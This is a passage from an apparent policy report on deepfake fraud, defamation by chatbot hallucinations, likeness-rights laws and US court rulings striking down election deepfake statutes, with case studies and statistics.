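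The FCC later fined Kramer $6 million, mainly because the calls had displayed a phone number associated with a former leader of the state's Democratic Party. The violation was transmitting false caller information with intent to defraud and cause harm, so the fine would have been just as lawful if Kramer had hired a human impressionist. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) records the FCC's finding that Kramer had caused nearly 10,000 illegal calls and showed no remorse. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay.

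The criminal case failed in June 2025, when a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. The defence argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, that the message never gave Biden's name, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. The jurors apparently accepted at least some of this. Nobody disputed who had organised the calls, so the prosecution seems to have failed because of the scope of the state's election offences, not because the deepfake was hard to trace.

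Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a non-partisan civic group, had more success in a civil suit, which requires less proof. Kramer took no part, and the court entered judgment by default. It awarded each voter $7,500, which was $500 under the telephone law plus $2,000 under two state laws, all tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly. According to the League, the judgment also permanently bars Kramer from running similar campaigns. All three voters had realised the call was fake and voted anyway. An ordinary fraud claim would have failed because it requires the victim to have relied on the deception, but the statutes set fixed sums that don't depend on reliance.

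The companies that carried the calls settled. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted them, agreed to pay $1 million to end the FCC's case and later settled with the voters. According to the League of Women Voters, Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters" and promised measures to prevent a repeat. The voters did not sue the supplier of the voice-cloning software.

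Kramer was fairly easy to pursue because he was an American who had confessed publicly. Yet the authorities had more success with Lingo, the phone company, which had a business to protect and could check callers' numbers without having to judge whether a voice was real.

### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025 that mentioned AI. Reported losses in those complaints totaled $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion reported across all complaints.

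| Type of fraud | Losses in AI-related complaints | Losses in all complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $632 million | $8.6 billion |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.0 billion |
| Tech and customer support scams | $19 million | $2.1 billion |
| Romance and confidence scams | $19 million | $929 million |

The FBI uses the category "business email compromise" for frauds like the one on the accounts clerk, in which someone impersonates an executive or supplier to divert a payment. Only about 1% of those losses were in reports that mentioned AI. "Distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, accounted for a little over $5 million in losses.

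These figures are probably too low. The FBI notes that many victims don't realise AI was involved, and good fakes are the most likely to go unnoticed. Some victims may also blame AI when it wasn't used, though, which would inflate the figures. A few large cases can also dominate the totals. Fideuram alone paid out €95 million in 2026, more than three times what the FBI recorded for AI-related business email compromise in all of 2025.

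British figures sort fraud by the kind of story victims were told, which makes AI's share harder to see. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, puts total payment fraud losses at £1.28 billion in 2025, up 4%. Losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending money themselves, rose 19% to £576.4 million, as Seers reported for Reuters.

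Losses from chief-executive fraud and other impersonation scams, which voice cloning should help most, fell to their lowest levels in records going back to 2020. Cloning may still have made these scams more effective, but the fall suggests that ordinary precautions can outweigh better fakes. UK Finance credits the banks' investment in prevention and their efforts to educate customers, though it has an obvious interest in giving them credit.

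### Whether punishment deters

Deterrence depends largely on the probability that a fraudster will be punished. None of these sources gives that probability, but the available numbers suggest it is low. In 2025, 13 joint operations by the FBI and Indian police led to about 175 arrests in India. That year the FBI received more than 80,000 complaints about the two kinds of fraud most associated with call centres, with losses above $2.9 billion. That is about one arrest for every 460 complaints. The comparison is crude, because police also made arrests elsewhere and one offender can have many victims. For example, Indian police arrested six people in December 2025 over a call centre that had allegedly defrauded more than 600 Americans.

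In Britain, a specialist police unit funded by the financial industry has secured 1,110 convictions since 2004. The industry recorded 4.06 million cases of fraud in 2025. Other police forces also prosecute fraud, but their convictions are very unlikely to bring the total close to the number of cases.

Punishment may not threaten the right people in the largest category of loss, cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. The FBI says that criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most of these scams, using trafficking victims as forced labour. The threat of prison can't deter someone who is forced to send fraudulent messages, and it could deter the bosses only if the country they live in is willing to arrest them.

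Lui and Miglionico also doubt, in *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*, that criminal penalties deter the makers of deepfakes, on the grounds that prosecutors must prove intent to deceive beyond reasonable doubt. Proving intent seems the lesser problem, since the intent is usually plain when a caller uses a stolen voice to ask for money. Finding the caller and bringing them to court is much harder.

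Victims can recover money even when nobody can identify the fraudster. When they report quickly, an FBI team asks banks to freeze the funds. In 2025 it did this in 3,900 cases, and banks froze $679 million, or 58% of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal. In one case, home buyers had sent $449,000 to someone impersonating their lawyers, and the full sum was still in the recipient's account when the FBI team intervened. Freezing funds can also deter fraud by reducing the expected gain. But the sum frozen was only about 3% of all reported losses, so most fraudsters have little reason to fear it.

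Sanctions probably deter established companies, such as Lingo, and individuals with something to lose. There is little sign that they deter organised groups abroad, which is a good reason to place some of the burden on others.

### Making banks bear the loss

Britain has gone furthest in making payment firms refund fraud victims. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. According to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, the regulator originally planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected. Banks can refuse to refund customers who were complicit or particularly careless, and can deduct up to £100 from each claim.

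The rule applies however the fraudster deceived the victim, so nobody has to prove that a voice was synthetic. It also charges the receiving bank, which previously had much less reason to close a fraudster's account because the victim was usually another bank's customer.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which introduced the scheme, reports that victims got back 88% of the money they lost in eligible scams during its first 18 months, or £316 million. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the monthly value of scams over Britain's main instant-payment system was about 21% lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. Payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. This calculation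 excludes refunds because the bank loses what the victim gains.

The causal evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The rule took effect for every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Frontier Economics relies partly on the finding that fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest, as one would expect if the new incentive worked. However, firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway. Many long-running investment scams from the first year had not yet come to light when the consultants collected their data, and some fraud may have moved to payments that the scheme doesn't cover.

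Much of the difference between the 21% fall and UK Finance's 19% rise comes from timing. UK Finance counts scams when banks close the claim, while Frontier Economics counts them when they happen, so an investment scam from 2023 can appear in UK Finance's figures for 2025. The two datasets are consistent once investment scams are excluded and the dates are aligned.

Banks have rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of care, and the regulator sees no sign of the recklessness that critics feared guaranteed refunds would cause. That is reassuring for now, but only 24% of consumers know about the policy, and the rest can hardly be taking more risks because of it.

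The scheme would not have helped the victims of the best-known corporate deepfakes, because it covers only individuals, very small businesses and small charities, and only payments within the UK. Arup and the invented manufacturing company would have had to bear their own losses. Excluding large companies makes some sense, because they can protect themselves more easily than a pensioner can.

### Sharing the loss more widely

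British banks complain that they alone must compensate victims, although 66% of authorised push payment cases start online and another 17% start by phone or text message. UK Finance wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute. In one trial, banks shared intelligence with a large platform, whose detection of fraudulent adverts rose by 30%. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* also calls for a "step-change" from those industries and promises data by the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use to reach victims.

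Lui and Miglionico propose spreading liability further, so that deepfake creators, developers of deepfake software, social media platforms and financial firms share responsibility for losses from deepfake scams. Developers and platforms would also need a licence before launching their applications. The proposal would complement the Consumer Duty, a British rule that requires financial firms to protect customers from foreseeable harm.

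Sharing liability between two banks is fairly simple because the payment shows which banks are involved, and both are licensed and able to pay. It is much harder to tell who was involved in a deepfake scam. The victim may not know which model produced the voice, or whether any model did, and the creator has usually disappeared. In practice, the platform and the bank would probably bear most of the cost, because the platform can see the advert and the bank can see the payment. A scheme limited to those two could cover every scam they handled, including those that involved no AI.

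## Defamation and rights over a person's likeness

Defamation law protects the person a lie is about, who may learn of it only after others have, whereas fraud law compensates people who lose money because they believed a lie.

### What a claimant has to prove

The details vary between states, but a claimant in a US defamation case generally has to prove that:

- the defendant made a false statement of fact;
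- the statement was about the claimant;
- the defendant communicated it to at least one other person, which lawyers call publication;
- the defendant was at fault;
- the statement did harm.

Some states presume that the worst kinds of accusation cause harm. Delaware does and Tennessee does not, according to *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware ruling on chatbot output.

How much fault a claimant must prove depends on who the claimant is. Private individuals usually have to show at least negligence, meaning that the defendant didn't take reasonable care over the facts. Public figures have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court set this standard, called "actual malice", in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), and it doesn't depend on spite. Many claims fail to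 meet it. In July 2026 a federal judge rejected a suit by Donald Trump's media company against the Washington Post because the company had no clear and convincing evidence of actual malice, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

### One fabricated video in three versions

Imagine that a former patient makes a video in which a surgeon appears to confess to operating while drunk, and posts it without a label. The surgeon has never operated drunk or said that she did.

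A clinician has a strong defamation case if a patient posts an AI-generated video of her making a confession he invented. Viewers will take the video to mean that she confessed, which is false even though nobody wrote a false sentence. Her face identifies her, posting the video publishes it, and the accusation could end her career. Fault is the easiest element to prove, because the patient knows that he made the confession up. A senator in her place could prove actual malice just as easily, since that standard protects journalists who get a story wrong but does little for someone who fabricates the evidence.

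People who share the video because they believe it face much less legal risk. Section 230 also protects users of online services when they pass on somebody else's content, so in the US the surgeon can usually sue only the maker.

If the patient labels the video as parody, the claim depends on whether a reasonable viewer would take the video as fact. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, cites the case of the preacher Jerry Falwell, who sued *Hustler* magazine over a mock advertisement about drunken preaching and incest. The jury rejected the libel claim because no reasonable reader would have believed the advertisement. It did award damages for emotional distress, but the Supreme Court overturned that award in 1988.

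A label doesn't guarantee the same result. If it appears only in a description that most viewers never open, a court might decide that a reasonable viewer would be fooled. The wording also matters, because viewers who saw the label "AI reconstruction" would know that the pictures were artificial but still conclude that the surgeon had operated drunk. A publisher could therefore comply with a labelling law and still face a defamation claim.

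In the last version, a stranger crops out the parody label and reposts the video as a leaked confession. The stranger has knowingly published a new false statement, and Section 230 probably wouldn't protect them. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court gave the example of a website operator who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork. The operator loses immunity because the deletion creates the libel, and cropping out a parody label has much the same effect. The patient would probably not be liable for the cropped version, and people who share it later can say they never saw a label, so the surgeon's claim depends on finding the stranger.

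The developer of the video model is hard to sue in all three versions because its system delivered the video only to the patient, who knew it was fake.

### When a chatbot invents the accusation

A chatbot's operator is more exposed to defamation claims because the chatbot gives answers directly to readers who may not know that an answer is false. Language models sometimes produce fluent statements with no basis in fact, called hallucinations. Nobody intends these falsehoods, so it is unclear who is at fault for them.

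Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun-rights commentator, brought an early test case against OpenAI. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary that falsely implicated Walters in embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Riehl doubted the claim and established within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had invented it.

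In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in Walters's defamation suit. The court gave three grounds (Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). It found that a reader in Riehl's position, who had seen repeated disclaimers and knew that ChatGPT made things up, would not have taken the answer as fact. It also found that Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual malice. Finally, Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damage.

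Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would produce falsehoods. The court replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a company would be liable for every mistake its language model made, however careful it had been. The court looked instead at what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would do. Goldman points out that relying on industry practice has a weakness, because OpenAI is big enough to set the practice itself.

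Walters reasonably objected to the disclaimers. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, he compared ChatGPT to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" The disclaimers mattered so much partly because Riehl had good reason to heed them, which people who type a name into a search engine may not have.

James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, is suing Google over its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. He alleges that in May and June 2025 they described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. They cited a Wikipedia page that contained no such claim. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let the case proceed on three of the four statements at issue (Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim*, 2026). The judge found Walters's case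 "wholly distinct", because someone searching for Keene's net worth wants facts. The judge also found that a link to an accurate source did not cure the false summary, and left for later the question of whether Google had shown a disclaimer. Keene's amended complaint, filed in October, alleges further false statements as late as 28 September 2026 (Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*, 2026).

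Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has better evidence of harm. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had filed no such lawsuit. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claim was false.

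Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, putting its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers this case considerably stronger than some earlier ones because Wolf River has evidence of lost business and is apparently not a public figure, so it would need to prove only negligence. The parties spent months disputing which court should hear the case. In January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. No court had yet ruled on the defamation claim itself.

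Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued two companies. He first sued Meta, whose chatbot had falsely said that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He dropped the case (Claims Journal, 2026) under an August 2025 settlement that made him an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI, so no court ruled on the claim.

Starbuck sued Google in Delaware that October over 22 outputs, including claims that he had sexually assaulted a minor, stalked women and shot a man in the leg. In July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case, which can now proceed to discovery, where the parties must hand over evidence.

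This win came under very lenient rules, since Delaware courts consider at this stage only whether success is possible. Adams even provisionally accepted two statements that Starbuck attributes to Google's AI itself: that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Language models generally don't have access to their usage logs or their developers' motives, so these admissions may well be hallucinations too.

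### How the tort reaches the developer

A public figure suing a company has to prove actual malice in the people responsible for the publication. At a newspaper, those people include the reporter and the editor, but nobody at Google reads an AI answer before a user does. Starbuck and Keene both try to meet this requirement by pointing to warnings they gave Google. Starbuck complained publicly in 2023 and wrote to Google's lawyers in July and August 2025, before the AI produced any of the 22 outputs. Keene says that Google apologised after each of his complaints but didn't fix the problem. If the responsible staff knew about the falsehoods and could have stopped them, a jury might find them reckless. Adams left open whether a letter to the legal department reaches the right people.

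American courts have said little about whether a company publishes what its model generates. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT's output is not publication, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. The Georgia court refused to dismiss the case but did not explain why. In Starbuck's case, Google assumed for the sake of argument that AI output can be defamatory, and it did not rely on Section 230 in asking for dismissal. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content.

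A Munich court gave a clearer answer in June 2026, when it ordered Google to stop spreading claims that linked several companies to an alleged fraud scheme. The claims had appeared in AI Overviews early that year, and a similar answer appeared even after the companies sent Google a formal warning. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* explains that the system had combined material from several websites into an answer that none of them contained. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the court called this "a self-contained statement". German courts can issue orders like this one without proof of fault, so the court didn't have to decide whose state of mind counted. Google said it would appeal.

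Google can't comply with an order like this by deleting an article, as a newspaper could, because its model composes each answer afresh and may repeat the accusation in other words. Keene, for instance, first complained about claims of a life sentence for murder, and the complaints now include claims of gun dealing. To comply, Google has to correct the model, filter its answers or stop it from discussing the person at all.

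OpenAI seems to have tried the last of these. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue because ChatGPT had generated false statements that he had gone to prison for bribery, which he had actually helped to expose. By late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to produce his name. That protected Hood, but it also blocked accurate answers about him and about anyone else called Brian Hood, so a rule about publication had in effect placed a small limit on what ChatGPT could generate.

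### Rights that need no deception

A song that imitates a famous singer's voice and is clearly labelled as AI-generated deceives nobody and may be flattering. The singer has no claim under defamation law but can have one under likeness rights, which depend on whether the person consented.

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024*, known as the ELVIS Act, has been in force since 1 July 2024. It gives everyone a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. "Voice" includes simulations, which covers human soundalikes too, according to Latham & Watkins' *The ELVIS Act*. People can sue anyone who makes their voice or likeness available to the public knowing that the use is unauthorised, and record companies can sue on behalf of artists under exclusive contract. A violation is also a misdemeanour, according to Holland & Knight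 (2024).

The clause on tools is narrower than Ball's criticism suggests. It covers a tool only if the tool's main purpose is to produce the likeness of "a particular, identifiable individual" and the supplier knows that the person hasn't authorised this. It would cover a model trained to sing like one star, but probably not a general voice-cloning service to which customers upload any voice they like. Courts should therefore find the clause easier to apply than Ball feared, but it doesn't cover most deepfake tools.

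The Act exempts news, satire, scholarship and some other uses to the extent that the First Amendment protects them. A film may also portray real people as themselves, unless it is meant to pass for an authentic recording and does so. The basic claim does not require deception, but a film-maker can lose this defence by deceiving viewers.

The NO FAKES Act would create a similar right across the United States. Donaldson (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, and that it would make individuals and companies liable for producing or distributing unauthorised replicas. The right would belong to everyone, not just celebrities. It would count as federal intellectual property, so Section 230 wouldn't shield online services from claims under it.

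Accounts differ on what the bill would require of platforms. Piracy Monitor's *Bi-partisan support for AI deepfakes bill* says they would be liable if they knew a replica was unauthorised. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) says they would have to monitor content and could owe up to $750,000 per work. The version introduced in 2025 also covered products designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas of specific people.

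Three Republican senators, including Ted Cruz, had already raised free-speech concerns about NO FAKES in committee, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that on 30 September Cruz single-handedly blocked a bill by Marsha Blackburn that would let people sue over deepfakes. Blackburn is the lead Republican sponsor of NO FAKES, and this was very probably the same bill. NO FAKES will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

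In 2025, Denmark's government proposed using copyright law to let people object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their face, body or voice without consent, with an exception for parody and satire. The protection would cover sharing an imitation but not making one, and would last until 50 years after the person's death. The government planned for it to take effect on 31 March 2026.

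| | Status | Users | Platforms | Toolmakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Yes | If they knowingly make an unauthorised likeness available | Only for tools mainly meant to reproduce a particular person |
| NO FAKES Act | Approved in committee, June 2026; not law | Yes | Yes, at least once they know | In the 2025 version, for products designed mainly for unauthorised replicas |
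| Danish proposal | Put forward in 2025; planned start March 2026 | If they share the imitation | Through requests for removal | No |

A likeness law that doesn't require deception protects people whose faces or voices others exploit openly. But it also covers more harmless uses, such as an affectionate tribute song, and relies on exemptions to permit them. A defamation claimant, by contrast, has to show that somebody published something false.

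### Suing after the damage

All of these rights are less useful if the claimant can't identify the defendant. In the US, the surgeon could sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena ordering the platform to hand over the account's details. Those details might lead to an internet provider, and the surgeon would then need another subpoena for the provider's records. If the poster used false details and hid their connection, the surgeon may not be able to identify them.

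Courts don't grant such requests automatically, because powerful people also use them to expose their critics. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's highest court required claimants to try to notify the anonymous speaker and to produce evidence for the parts of their case that they could prove without knowing who the speaker was. The surgeon could probably provide that evidence by swearing that she never made the confession. MLRC's *Digital Review September 2025* (2025), a media-law bulletin, shows why some such requirements are needed. It describes subpoenas to Meta over users who had criticised immigration raids and named individual agents. A judge told Meta not to comply while the users challenged the subpoenas.

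Identifying a defendant does little for a claimant if the defendant cannot pay damages. Suing one who can pay is still expensive and slow. Goldman counted at least six lawyers from three firms representing OpenAI in the Walters case. Keene first complained to Google in May 2025 and waited until September 2026 for a ruling that he could continue. Candidates cannot expect a judgment before polling day, although courts have cited defamation suits as an alternative to election deepfake laws.

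Fixed statutory damages solve the problem of putting a dollar value on reputational harm. They make small claims worth bringing, as in the New Hampshire voters' suit over the robocall that faked Biden's voice, unless the defendant can't pay.

The surgeon would probably benefit more from quick removal than from damages two years later. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) says the NO FAKES Act would require platforms to take down unlicensed deepfakes, a duty that US law already imposes for intimate images. Removal doesn't require identifying the maker or proving their intent. But by the time she finds the video and complains, her patients may already have seen it.

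## Election deepfake laws and why US courts have struck several down

A court ruling after an election comes too late to undo the damage to a candidate from a fake that voters believed on polling day. More than half of US states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen that The Washington Times (2026) reported in January. Most of these laws punish whoever distributes the fake rather than restrict the software, so they ought to show how well regulating use can work. But since August 2025, federal judges have ruled against such laws in California, Hawaii and Montana.

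### The parts of a statute

Suppose someone posts a realistic fake video ten days before an election, showing a candidate for governor promising donors that she will close rural hospitals. Whether the poster has broken an election deepfake law depends first on how the law defines a deepfake. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* quotes Minnesota's definition, which covers images and recordings "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" they show real speech or conduct. California and Hawaii adopted similar tests, and the hospital video would probably meet all three.

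These laws usually apply only for a set period before an election. The poster must have had a particular state of mind, such as knowing that the video was fake. A label may make the video lawful if it meets the law's wording and size requirements. These laws also specify who can take the poster to court and what the penalty is.

| | Minnesota § 609.771 | California AB 2839 | Hawaii Act 191 | Montana SB 25 |
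|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Realistic fakes of a person's speech or conduct, made public without their consent | Fakes of candidates, officials or voting equipment that would pass for an authentic record | Believable digital fakes that support or oppose a candidate or ballot measure | AI content in campaign material that misrepresents a candidate |
| Period | 90 days before an election or party convention, and after absentee voting starts | 120 days before an election; for some content, also 60 days after | February to the general election in even-numbered years | 60 days before an election or before voting begins (accounts differ) |
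| State of mind | Knew or should have known that it was fake, and meant to injure a candidate or influence the result | Knew that it was false or was reckless about the truth | Reckless about the risk of harming a candidate or changing votes | Meant to deceive voters |
| Satire | No express exemption, but labelled parody falls outside the definition | Lawful with a prescribed label | Lawful with a prescribed label | Disclaimer required on negative AI adverts |
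| Who can act | Prosecutors; the person depicted and injured candidates can seek injunctions | The government and anyone who received the content | Prosecutors, the campaign regulator, the person depicted, candidates and voters' organisations | The campaign regulator and prosecutors, including after complaints by candidates |
| Consequences | Criminal penalties; candidates who break the law forfeit their nomination or office | Injunctions, damages and legal costs | Fines, damages, injunctions and criminal penalties | Civil and criminal penalties |
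| Main ruling | Preliminary injunction refused, February 2026 | Unconstitutional, August 2025 | Unconstitutional, January 2026 | Probably unconstitutional, September 2026 |

KPAX's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026) says the law applies within 60 days before an election. The lawyers challenging it say the 60 days come before voting begins, which would be considerably earlier for people who vote by post.

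### The constitutional protection for lies

*United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 Supreme Court case, is the background to all these rulings. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, told a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor, the highest US military decoration. This was a lie, and the federal Stolen Valor Act made it a crime.

Six of the nine justices held the statute unconstitutional, though they disagreed about why. Four rejected the idea that speech loses its protection just because it is false. They thought the government could expose people who lied about receiving medals by publishing a database of medal winners. The other two, Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan, applied a less demanding test. They observed that laws against lying usually require a specific harm or have other limits, and they warned that prosecuting political lies is especially dangerous because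 a prosecution could change an election result.

Governments can still punish lies in a few traditional categories, including fraud and defamation. In 2013 Congress rewrote the Stolen Valor Act to cover only people who lie about medals to obtain money or some other tangible benefit. A state that wants to punish election deepfakes can likewise keep its law within one of these categories, or it can try to satisfy strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

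### Kohls v. Bonta

Christopher Kohls publishes political satire under the name "Mr Reagan". In July 2024 he posted a video, labelled as parody, in which an AI-generated version of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it on X without mentioning that it was parody, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal. That September, Newsom signed AB 2839 and a companion bill, and Kohls sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

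The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and the commentator Kelly Chang Rickert later joined *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked AB 2839 in October 2024 and found it unconstitutional in August 2025.

Mendez first found that the law discriminated by content, because it covered only certain subjects, such as candidates and ballots, and only false depictions of them. It also discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes likely to "harm" a candidate's prospects but not those likely to help. On this reading, the law would ban the hospital video but allow an equally false video of the same candidate promising to save the hospitals. Finally, it discriminated by speaker, because broadcasters and candidates who faked footage of themselves could use disclaimers, and broadcasters and websites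 were exempt from damages.

Mendez's finding that the law discriminated by viewpoint is debatable. A fake that helps one candidate presumably harms her opponent's electoral prospects, so the law may have been less one-sided than he thought. But a law that singles out election content would face strict scrutiny even if it treated every viewpoint equally, and California accepted that strict scrutiny applied.

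#### Why the law was not like fraud or defamation law

California argued that AB 2839 fit within the traditional exceptions because lies meant to manipulate voters cause real harm. Mendez replied that defamation law gives a remedy for harm to a particular person's reputation, whereas AB 2839 covered content merely "reasonably likely" to cause harm, including vague harm to electoral prospects. Unlike fraud law, AB 2839 did not require that a victim relied on the lie or suffered an injury.

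That argument works better for civil fraud than for criminal fraud, because prosecutors in wire fraud cases don't have to prove reliance or loss either. The more important difference is probably that a wire fraudster wants money or property, while someone who posts the hospital video wants to change votes, as does almost everyone else who speaks about an election.

Mendez was most troubled by who could sue under AB 2839. Anyone who received a prohibited video could seek an injunction, damages and legal costs, even from someone who had only reposted it. In defamation law, by contrast, the claimant is the person whose reputation suffered. An activist could have sued under AB 2839 to silence an opposing satirist without having suffered any harm, and even a weak lawsuit can be expensive to defend.

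#### A good reason but the wrong means

Strict scrutiny first required the state to have a compelling interest, and Mendez agreed that it did. The legislature had cited actual deepfakes, including the New Hampshire robocall that imitated Joe Biden. The state's expert said deepfakes could confuse voters, discourage some from voting and reduce trust in results.

California lost on the second requirement, that the law restrict speech no more than necessary. Mendez identified three kinds of less restrictive alternative. People could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement. The legislature could have written a narrower statute. The state could also have relied on counter-speech, which means answering a falsehood with accurate information, or on teaching people to recognise fakes.

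The experts disagreed about whether counter-speech works against deepfakes. California's witness argued that deepfakes are "sticky", meaning they remain persuasive after correction, and that they spread too fast for governments to answer. The plaintiffs' witness pointed to Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts, and to the chatbot Grok. Strict scrutiny required the state to prove that such alternatives would fail, and Mendez held that it hadn't.

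This is the least convincing part of the judgment. If the hospital video appears on the evening before polling day, even a good correction may reach many voters too late, and a defamation suit would certainly come too late. Grok can check facts quickly, but chatbots sometimes get facts wrong by making them up. Still, California could have addressed these concerns with a law that applied only to the last few days of a campaign, instead of the four months covered by AB 2839.

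The state also asked Mendez to uphold the law because some of its applications, such as those against defamatory videos, were lawful. He refused, holding that a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so every time the state applies it. He added that AB 2839 covered defamation and fraud only because it was broad enough to cover both protected and unprotected speech.

#### Labels that spoil the joke

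California also argued that satirists could still publish their work if they labelled it. The label had to state that the material "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", and it had to be so large that it would have filled the screen in many videos.

The state compared the compelled labels with rules that make political advertisers reveal who paid for an advert, which courts review under a more lenient test. Mendez held that strict scrutiny applied to compelled labels too. He also thought satire was different, because a compulsory disclaimer inside a creative work changes the work and, in his words, "would kill the joke".

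California offered to drop the size requirement. Mendez thought this would leave a strange law that made satirists label their work but required no label from people who seriously intended to deceive. He didn't say that requiring a smaller label on all deceptive election content would be constitutional. But such a law would not single out satire, and its supporters could argue that a small label burdens speakers much less than a ban.

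#### Nobody could say what was illegal

Mendez also found the law unconstitutionally vague under the Fourteenth Amendment. He gave the example of a satirical video in which a candidate calls for open borders. It might please the candidate's core supporters and repel other voters, so nobody could say in advance whether it would harm her prospects.

The problem was evident when Mendez asked the state's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered Kohls's Harris video, which had started the case, and the lawyer took no position. California had argued earlier that a voter could have believed the video was real.

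### The duty on platforms

The companion bill, AB 2655, applied to large platforms instead of users. It would have required them to remove deceptive fakes of candidates that users reported close to an election (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). Mendez struck it down on 5 August 2025, more than three weeks before his judgment on AB 2839.

He did so under Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for users' posts, and not because of how California defined a deepfake. A state that penalises a platform for leaving up a user's post will probably face the same objection, however carefully it describes the post, unless one of Section 230's exceptions applies. Congress has more freedom because it can change Section 230.

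X Corp., which owns X, was among the companies that challenged AB 2655. In April 2025 it also sued over Minnesota's law, which makes it a crime to "disseminate" a deepfake and might therefore apply to a platform. X argued that the law violated Section 230 and the First Amendment, because a platform at risk of prosecution would remove lawful posts to be safe.

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in September 2025. The state filed its opening brief in January 2026, and the plaintiffs answered in March. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute describes only arguments about AB 2655, so the court may not decide whether a state can punish people who post election deepfakes. If the judges agree that Section 230 blocks AB 2655, they won't need to consider the First Amendment.

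### Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii's law was in some ways broader than California's. It prohibited distributing a believable digital fake "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate's reputation or prospects, or of changing how people voted. In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii permanently blocked the law on 30 January, three days before it was due to take effect for that year's elections.

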